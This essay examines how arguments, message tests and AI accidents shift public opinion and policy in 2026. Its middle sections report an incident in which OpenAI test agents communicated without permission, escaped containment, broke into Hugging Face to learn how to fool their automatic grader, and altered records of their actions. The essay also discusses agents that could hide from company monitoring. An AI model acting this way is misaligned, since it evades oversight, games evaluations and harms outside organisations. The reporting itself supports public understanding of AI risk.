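| Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | Headlines about extinction (Hoes and Gilardi) | 0.25–0.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 | Yes |
| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | One argument, without counterarguments (AI Impacts) | About 1.3 points | Dummy argument only |
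| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | An hour-long event (Kestin and Soares) | About 6 points | No |
| Wanting politicians to intervene | A pessimistic statement (Battiston and colleagues) | 6.7 points | Yes |
| Willingness to sign a petition | The same statement | No significant change | Yes |

All the changes are small. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the distance from bottom to top. Small changes can still matter in politics, where a six-point shift among voters often decides an election, but only if they last until people vote.

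### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners also want to know which dangers to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst.

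Forcing people to choose stops them from calling everything important, as voters could in the exit polls. But this method only ranks the themes of the 18 messages against each other, and a theme's rank doesn't show whether its messages moved people to act. The test also didn't record whether anybody signed a petition or contacted a politician, and Battiston and colleagues found that people's actions can fall far short of their intentions.

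The wording of individual messages also affected the ranking. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and would have had an average score without it. Each theme had only three messages, so a few better sentences about extinction might have improved its position too. Extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their result when they say that it did worst in every demographic group.

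They think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about their own death and dismiss whatever reminds them of it. The test did not examine this, and a simpler explanation is that people find extinction unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it less likely than present harms whichever headlines they read. In AI Impacts' poll, the arguments that most raised probabilities described familiar human activities getting out of hand, while arguments about dangerous new kinds of agent ranked lower.

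Messages about jobs and children may win attention without doing much to reduce the dangers that worry these campaigners most. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will give AI more weight in politics and create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. But a parent who joins a campaign to keep children off chatbots may be satisfied once a law does that. Opposition to data centres may be similarly narrow, since most opponents gave reasons that had little to do with AI itself. No experiment has followed people recruited over one AI problem to see whether they later support action on another.

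Jobs may also be a weaker theme in elections than in message tests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Borwein and colleagues, cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that voters did not reward candidates for promising to protect workers from automation and AI as they did for promising protection from offshoring.

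### Showing people what AI can do

Nearly all these experiments relied on words. Battiston and colleagues describe an exception, a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of the workers' own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The written statements Battiston and colleagues used did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job.

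After hearing a speech about the labour market, an accountant can still think that AI threatens only other people's jobs. That is harder to believe after watching a video of an AI preparing accounts. Videos could therefore lead people who expect fewer jobs overall to worry about their own. They can also mislead, because a model that succeeds once on film may fail too often to do the job every day. A fair demonstration would also show the failures.

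The large experiments are also getting old. Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues all collected their main data in 2024. No published randomised test of messages seems to date from after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. However, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that used the incident.

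The events of 2026 could have made people easier or harder to persuade. A forecast of human-level AI by 2030 probably sounds less far-fetched than it did in March 2024. But the Harvard talk had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. By September 2026, most Americans said they had followed news of the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, so fewer people may now be hearing the warnings for the first time.

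## Do accidents convince people where arguments do not?

Arguments and forecasts seem to shift opinion only a little, so some people who worry about AI expect an accident to do more. They use the term "warning shot" for an AI accident or near miss serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Other events have had this effect. By 1957 most Americans vaguely knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and was testing long-range missiles, but few thought much about it until the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik. Within a year, Congress had passed a law to spend far more on education.

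AI accidents of about the right size to convince people are plausible. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that AI systems can be extremely good at some tasks and very poor at others, so one might attempt something dangerous and fail publicly. An AI that expected its developers to change its goals might also act before it was capable of succeeding.

An accident changes minds about AI only if people notice it, see that AI caused it, and cannot easily dismiss it as bad luck or someone's carelessness. It also has to happen early enough to leave time for a response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay that argues for halting the development of more general AI, adds that the accident should be sudden and turn people against further AI development. Sputnik would not meet the last condition, because the United States responded by competing harder.

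People notice an attack more for its disruption to daily life than for its technical sophistication. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

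### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got out of the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the worst of the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured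 tests. Meta and Google have reported similar incidents.

OpenAI published its full account on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged in May and that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

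On the same day, three outside investigators published what they had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked so they could fool it. Some also tried to alter the records of what they had done, though they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

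The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but under their agreement with the company they could examine only the agents' behaviour, almost all of it between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of the investigation blamed OpenAI for these restrictions and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash. The findings about the agents are still good evidence, since the investigators could read about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning.

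Many specialists soon called the incident a warning shot. The term appears in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) and in the title of the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). The table compares the incident with two accidents that *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers. The middle columns give that essay's judgements, and the last column applies the same conditions to the July incident.

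| Condition | Pandemic that AI helped to start | AI-assisted attack on vital services | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice it | Yes | Yes | Partly, since daily life went on as usual |
| It happens suddenly | Yes | Doubtful, as attacks may worsen gradually | Yes |
| People see that AI caused it | Doubtful, as origins are hard to trace | Probably | Yes, because OpenAI said so |
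| It surprises people | Yes | Only if it is unusually severe | Yes, including one of the investigators |
| It turns people against AI development | Doubtful, as AI would help to fight the disease | Doubtful, as AI would help with defence | Unclear |

AI's role in the Hugging Face incident is clearer than it would be in the imagined pandemic, though a pandemic would do vastly more harm. It is clear only because OpenAI found the evidence and published it, as it later did with the Medicare portal. The incident's main weakness as a warning is that few people noticed it.

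### What the focus groups heard

The most direct evidence that the incident could persuade people comes from focus groups Engagious held in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script about AI. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to future catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

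In the first round, the script's case for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

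OpenAI had admitted responsibility a week before the first round, so the incident was already public when the warnings failed to move conservatives. News coverage alone did little to persuade people who had missed it or had not grasped what the accident meant. Somebody had to tell them what had happened and explain why it mattered.

The result is promising but weak. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. It also doesn't say who commissioned the work, which was plainly meant to find a persuasive case for regulation. No control group heard the old script in August, so the second set of participants may simply have been easier to persuade. There had also been two more weeks of news about AI by then.

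Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not worked because users did not think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which worked much better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Part of the improvement may have come from the speaker seeming more credible for admitting the resemblance, or from the films helping people picture what had happened.

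Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe may also matter less for policy than Engagious expected. First-round participants supported all six proposed measures, including incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. So the accident may have made a grave danger believable without adding much support for measures people already liked. It might still have made those measures a higher priority, but the groups did not test that.

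### Accident or endorsement?

Warnings from inside the industry soon followed the accident. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the means to slow development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade, according to The Straits Times. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate. Altman, who heads OpenAI, said he agreed.

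People can judge an accident for themselves once they know the facts, but an endorsement persuades them only if they trust the person making it. A warning from an employee who resigns is more credible because the employee has given something up. A chief executive's call for a slower pace is harder to interpret, because a slowdown could cost the company money or protect its lead over smaller rivals.

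Opinion polls in 2026 could not separate the two, because the events came so close together:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the intrusion | Accident |
| 28 July | Employees publish their letter | Endorsement |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its own incidents | Accident |
| August | 36% say AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | Poll |
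| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | Accident |
| Early September | An Anthropic researcher resigns | Endorsement |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Endorsement |
| 20 September | 39% say AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | Poll |

The rise from 36% to 39% is small enough to be chance. If both polls had the September poll's margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is

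√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

which is larger than the rise. Even a real rise would say little about the accident, because the August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure. Any immediate effect of the July news should already have been in the 36%.

Comparing 2026 with earlier years doesn't help much either. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good had already risen sharply in the year to March, four months before the accident (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, but a fall over a year could have many causes. YouGov polled Americans on 18–21 September, after both the accident and Amodei's essay, and found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

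The dangers people worry about might help show whether the incident influenced them. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People worried about hacking long before the incident, though it may have added to their concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. No human attacker directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so if the incident shaped public opinion, its most unusual feature did not become the main fear.

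The endorsements may have reached more people than the accident did. By September, most Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. A month earlier, most participants in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the intrusion. The comparison is rough because focus groups are not representative and many more people may have learned of the incident from later coverage. The accident may also have persuaded people indirectly, by leading insiders to speak out. The employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests a connection, though its organisers may have started earlier.

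An experiment with four groups could separate these effects. One group would read about the accident, another the warnings from company leaders, a third both, and a fourth neither. Comparing each of the first two groups with the fourth would show the effect of each text by itself, and comparing the third with the second would show whether the accident makes the warnings more believable. Many people have already heard the warnings, so researchers would also need to ask participants what they knew beforehand.

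### Opinion after nuclear accidents

Nuclear power offers a longer record of how accidents affect opinion. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, so it resembles the Hugging Face incident more closely than the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 did. In CBS News polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after Three Mile Island. Approval stood at 34% after Chernobyl, recovered to 57% by 2008, and fell to 43% in the days after Fukushima.

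These changes are large, but the polls were years apart, so not all of each fall is due to the accident. Gallup found 57% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy just before the Fukushima accident, and 57% again a year after it. Gallup asked about using nuclear energy rather than building plants, so the two series aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that much of the American reaction to a distant accident can fade within a year. After Three Mile Island, which was on American soil, approval had at least seven years to recover before Chernobyl but did not return to its old level.

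Distance mattered in other countries too. WIN-Gallup International polled people in 47 countries in the weeks after Fukushima. Support for nuclear energy fell from 57% to 49% across all of them, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. People reported their earlier views from memory, which can exaggerate or hide a change. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013) compared surveys from before and after the accident and found that the Japanese had become much less willing to accept nuclear power, while British attitudes had hardly changed.

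The best way to measure such a change is to question the same people twice. Visschers and Siegrist (2013) did this with 790 people in Switzerland, five months before Fukushima and again directly after it. Participants accepted and trusted nuclear power less the second time. But their trust before the accident strongly influenced their trust afterwards, so the accident lowered trust without erasing the earlier differences between people.

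If AI follows the same pattern, a single accident could shift opinion by ten or twenty points in the country where it happens and much less elsewhere, and part of the shift could disappear within a year. The Hugging Face incident probably had a smaller effect, since nobody had to leave home and no one's electricity depended on it. Nuclear accidents also happened at particular plants, which their neighbours could oppose. The campaigns against data centres suggest that such opposition is easier to keep up than general unease about software.

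Americans were also unusually ready to take the accident at Three Mile Island seriously. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. Nobody knows how much the film added to the reaction, but people who had seen it did not need an expert to explain why a damaged reactor was frightening. Engagious' participants seem to have used films about AI in a similar way.

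### How people explain a warning away

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is a mistake to count on accidents to convince people. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that most would end in confusion. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The news comes out one hospital at a time, with one blaming a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Others disbelieve the finding or argue about end-of-life care instead.

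In her view, an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do next. ChatGPT convinced her because she had long thought about what a computer would need to hold a conversation, and she left her job to campaign for a pause. Someone who hadn't thought about this would have seen an impressive program and moved on.

The focus groups partly support Elmore, because the incident persuaded people once someone had explained it. But they also suggest that the explanation needn't come years in advance. Most participants arrived knowing nothing about the incident, and an explanation within a single session was enough to change how they saw future dangers. A campaign that quickly explained an accident after it happened might therefore do much of what Elmore wants done beforehand, though it would have to reach the public while others were offering competing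 explanations.

The Hugging Face incident produced such explanations. OpenAI (2026) first announced it under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a "security incident". A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were just completing a task and had been looking for test answers. The public did not learn until 26 August that the agents had mainly been trying to fool the marking system. By then, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was describing the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had also believed that the agents were looking for the answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she had got wrong before seeing the evidence, including the number of agents and how far they would go to help one another.

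Even after the full reports came out, readers of Cotra's essay offered milder explanations. One asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the machines from the internet. Another suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their task. Both have a point, since OpenAI had run the models without the safeguards it uses in public products, and the agents' goal did come from the test. Better isolation would stop agents from getting out, but the lack of it does not explain why hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had asked for. And an agent that breaks into another company to complete a task is dangerous whatever its reasons. Some people rejected the whole subject, including Donald Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax".

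In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of a technology the same account of a breakdown that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, while opponents focused on the breakdown itself. Both groups tended to become more confident in the views they already held. A warning shot stops short of catastrophe by definition, so people can always interpret it in either way.

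Even a much worse accident might do little to convince the firmest sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said how they would react to AI accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They would raise their estimate of the danger only from 0.10% to 0.25%. That looks like stubbornness, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes it look less so:

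new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Sceptics who move from 0.10% to 0.25% are treating the evidence as about 2.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who started at 10% and read the evidence the same way would end at about 22%, so the sceptics' reaction is small mainly because they start so low. Accidents on that scale may still deserve a factor higher than 2.5, and people may not know in advance how such a disaster would affect them.

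People may also get used to accidents. Elmore thinks this has already happened with deception. AI safety researchers once agreed that catching a model deceiving its developers would be a reason to stop. But when Anthropic observed this in an experiment, experts argued about what it meant, and the public has since grown used to chatbots that lie. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a similar process with armed robots. Police drones have dropped tear gas, and machines in Ukraine have captured a position without any soldiers present, but each step was close enough to the last that none caused worldwide alarm.

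Accidents involving AI agents may hold people's attention at first, because a subject that has made headlines tends to stay in the news even when later events are smaller. After several more incidents without serious injuries, people could get bored and reasonably conclude that such accidents are tolerable, just as they tolerate frequent data thefts. That conclusion would be sound if the accidents stayed the same size, but badly wrong if each one involved more capable agents, because a run of harmless incidents is little evidence of what stronger agents could do.

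Cotra fears there may not be another warning this clear. The agents in the July incident focused on fooling an automatic marker and made little effort to hide from people, which is partly why investigators could reconstruct what they did. She thinks that within about six months of her essay, agents will probably be able to stay hidden inside an AI company, and that they could use this to influence later models. This is her personal view, and there is no agreed scale behind her estimate that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Companies can also improve their monitoring, as OpenAI says it has. But if agents learn to hide faster than companies learn to detect them, visible accidents could become rarer as the danger grows, and the public could mistake that for progress.

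## When a society does pay attention, does it prepare?

Research on natural disasters gives some reason to doubt that a worried public will push its government to prepare, which is what people who warn about AI usually hope for. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared what the US government spent on disasters in each county with how that county voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted payments to victims as relief, and counted flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness.

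They looked at spending in the three years before each election. To avoid mistaking a county's permanent loyalties for a reaction to spending, they compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings. The president's party did better where it had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness made no measurable difference to its vote.

Preparedness nevertheless saved far more money than it cost. A county that spent 1% more on it had roughly 0.1% less damage later. Disasters did $16.5 billion of damage in an average year, while the government spent only $195 million preparing for them, so 0.1% of the damage was about eight times as much money as 1% of the spending. Healy and Malhotra's full estimate is that a dollar of preparedness saved more than $7 within a single election cycle and about $15 in all.

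Spending shifted toward relief, which voters rewarded. Federal relief rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to 53 cents. Some of the preparedness money went to preparing for terrorism instead. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that after a big earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992, critics complained mainly about the failure to help victims.

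Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are to blame. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention stayed well ahead after participants read the arguments for relief. Participants also preferred imaginary politicians who had spent money on prevention. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention pass as often as other measures.

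Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters reward relief because they hear about it. Relief follows a disaster already in the news, but few people learn that a town has strengthened a flood wall. State legislators also wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief, so they may not publicise prevention. Survey participants were told exactly what each imaginary politician had done, which real voters seldom know. The survey is therefore good evidence of what well-informed voters would reward, while election results show what voters reward in practice.

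A politician who requires AI companies to monitor their agents has the same problem, because voters rarely give a government credit for preventing an intrusion. Regularly publishing the number of intrusions that monitoring stops would help, but companies hold most of that information.

### Pandemics, ozone and the year 2000

Funding to prepare for pandemics tends to rise after an outbreak and then fall. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress greatly increased its grants to help states prepare for health emergencies. The main programme received about $940 million in 2002 but only about $675 million in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. Between those years, Congress approved large emergency sums for particular outbreaks, including more than $5 billion for Ebola in 2014. When COVID-19 arrived, many local health departments were short of staff.

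Attention to the ozone layer led to more lasting action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. Governments tightened the limits several times after public attention had faded, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

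The Year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, others that the danger had been exaggerated. The fault did disrupt an American spy-satellite system for days. But Italy and Russia had done much less to prepare and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. Those countries relied less on computers, though, and could use software that others had already repaired.

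| Problem | Deadline | Who had to act | How to tell whether the response was working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | None | Legislatures, every year | Hard to tell before the next outbreak |
| Ozone layer | None | Governments and a few chemical producers | Regular measurements of the atmosphere |
| Year 2000 | 1 January 2000 | Every organisation with old software | Tests before the date |
| Advanced AI | None | Governments and a few developers | Partly, through tests and incident reports |

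The ozone response lasted because it no longer depended on attention. The treaty's limits stayed in force unless governments changed them, whereas the health grants needed a new vote every year. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, so they had less reason to resist. Organisations repaired their software because they would have suffered if it failed, and they couldn't postpone the repairs because the date was fixed.

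Advanced AI resembles the ozone problem in that a few companies make the product. But these companies have no harmless substitute to sell, and a ban would hurt their customers much more than giving up a propellant did. Advanced AI also has no deadline, so governments can always postpone action for another year, as they do with pandemics. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that it matters a great deal whether a burst of attention creates a permanent duty or only a temporary budget.

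### What governments did after the incidents

The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement without legal force that Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), companies promise to monitor their models during training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board oversees the process.

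The accord is quite relevant to the July attack on Hugging Face, since it specifically asks companies to stop models from hacking into systems. It also covers training, the stage when several of the year's incidents happened and when it is doubtful that existing European law applies. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

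On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has missed a date, but it will be much harder for them to tell whether an auditor the company chose and paid has done a careful audit.

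A few days before the accord, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology. Neither country has to report anything through the channel. It could still be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials would have somebody to call before deciding that the attack was deliberate.

California already had a law on incident reports when its attorney general sued OpenAI and its governor made new proposals in November. New laws on automated decisions about people take effect there and in Colorado on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). These new laws are enforceable, but they cover things like software that screens job applicants, rather than agents that break into computers.

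Congress did little before the midterm elections. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only action Congress could plausibly take in time was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. On 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives.

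Democrats can't make law alone, even with these large majorities. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) concludes that Congress can investigate, fund, delay and decline, but probably can't enact a different AI policy without the president's signature.

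Democrats could still use the power to investigate immediately. Their committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. Australia did not learn of the Medicare intrusion for 84 days, mostly because OpenAI had not detected it. A 48-hour limit that starts at detection would not shorten that part of the delay.

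Of the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing the year's incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July attack would probably not have met that standard, but the reporting requirement could have applied. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was ready.

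| Measure | Where it stood in early December 2026 | Legally enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies had signed | No |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments had announced it | No |
| California's law on incident reports | In force since January | Yes |
| US rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers abroad | Issued on 16 November | Yes |
| Local restrictions on data centres | Voters had approved dozens | Mostly, though some votes were advisory |
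| FRONTIER Act | Awaiting votes in Congress | Only if it becomes law |

California's law is older than the incidents. The American measures in the table that are both new and enforceable concern chips and buildings, and none of these measures would make a company notice sooner that its agents had escaped.

### The argument over slowing down

The Trump administration bases its AI policy on its 2025 AI Action Plan. According to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration aims to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and get allies to use American AI, so that the United States stays ahead of China. The administration also accepts that some limits may be necessary.

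There are serious arguments for this. If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers might catch up, and a government that doesn't answer to voters could then have the most capable AI. A country that has fallen behind also has little to offer in negotiations about safety. Delay also postpones new medicines and better defences against hackers, and nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited. A law written in 2026 could force companies to keep using methods that researchers have abandoned by 2028, while a voluntary agreement can change in weeks. The accord says its measures may later become law.

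Londono (2026) also makes a tactical argument in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He writes that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and thinks this favours modest rules that deal with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

Supporters of binding rules reply that companies are least likely to keep voluntary promises when those promises matter most. A company that delays its best model for another month of checks may lose customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to check less than it would like. A law removes this disadvantage by applying to every company, including those that never signed the accord. Some business leaders agree. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports,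 liability rules, and government power to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk.

Competition with China is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one against most of the other proposals. Reporting an intrusion within 48 hours hardly slows research. Secure testing may even protect an American lead, because a company that can't keep its own agents inside a test environment may also struggle to keep foreign spies out. How much a pause would hurt the United States depends on how far ahead it is and whether China would pause too, and outsiders know little about either.

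### The data centre down the road

Americans have been much more decisive about data centres. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). An August survey had found 65% of adults opposed, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans (Talking Points Memo).

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 local measures in ten states on election day. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them, usually with about three quarters of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters opposed the council's decision to rezone land for a developer, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved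 large industrial projects. The ballot there did not use the words "data center", and only 430 people voted, so little can be concluded from the result.

Lundry concludes that voters were angry about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it they could see. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent a fear of being replaced by AI as well as rising energy prices. The August survey doesn't settle who is right, because respondents mentioned distrust of AI and the cost of utilities about equally often, and the environment more often than either.

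Whatever voters' reasons, their opposition could affect advanced AI, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power. If enough places refused construction, building would become slower and more expensive. But a company that loses a vote in one town can try another town, state or country, and its existing models would keep running. A construction ban also doesn't ensure that anyone monitors what those models do.

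Politicians can satisfy voters with little effort. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but during the 2026 campaign he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. A campaign group then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic system. The group could discover this because permits are public documents. If a company quietly stopped reviewing its agents' records, no public document would show it.

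In Washington too, the bills that advanced were mostly about more everyday concerns than losing control of AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). In 2024, parties had mostly avoided the subject. But a government could deal with all of these complaints and still be unprepared for an AI agent that escapes.

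### Parties and races

When an issue becomes a mark of party loyalty, as climate policy has, one party can undo what the other has done. AI has not reached that point. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and in November members of both parties started a House caucus on AI safety that plans to help Congress respond quickly to incidents. But the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and was prepared to go ahead without its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would require more of companies and leave stricter state laws in place, but it could lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

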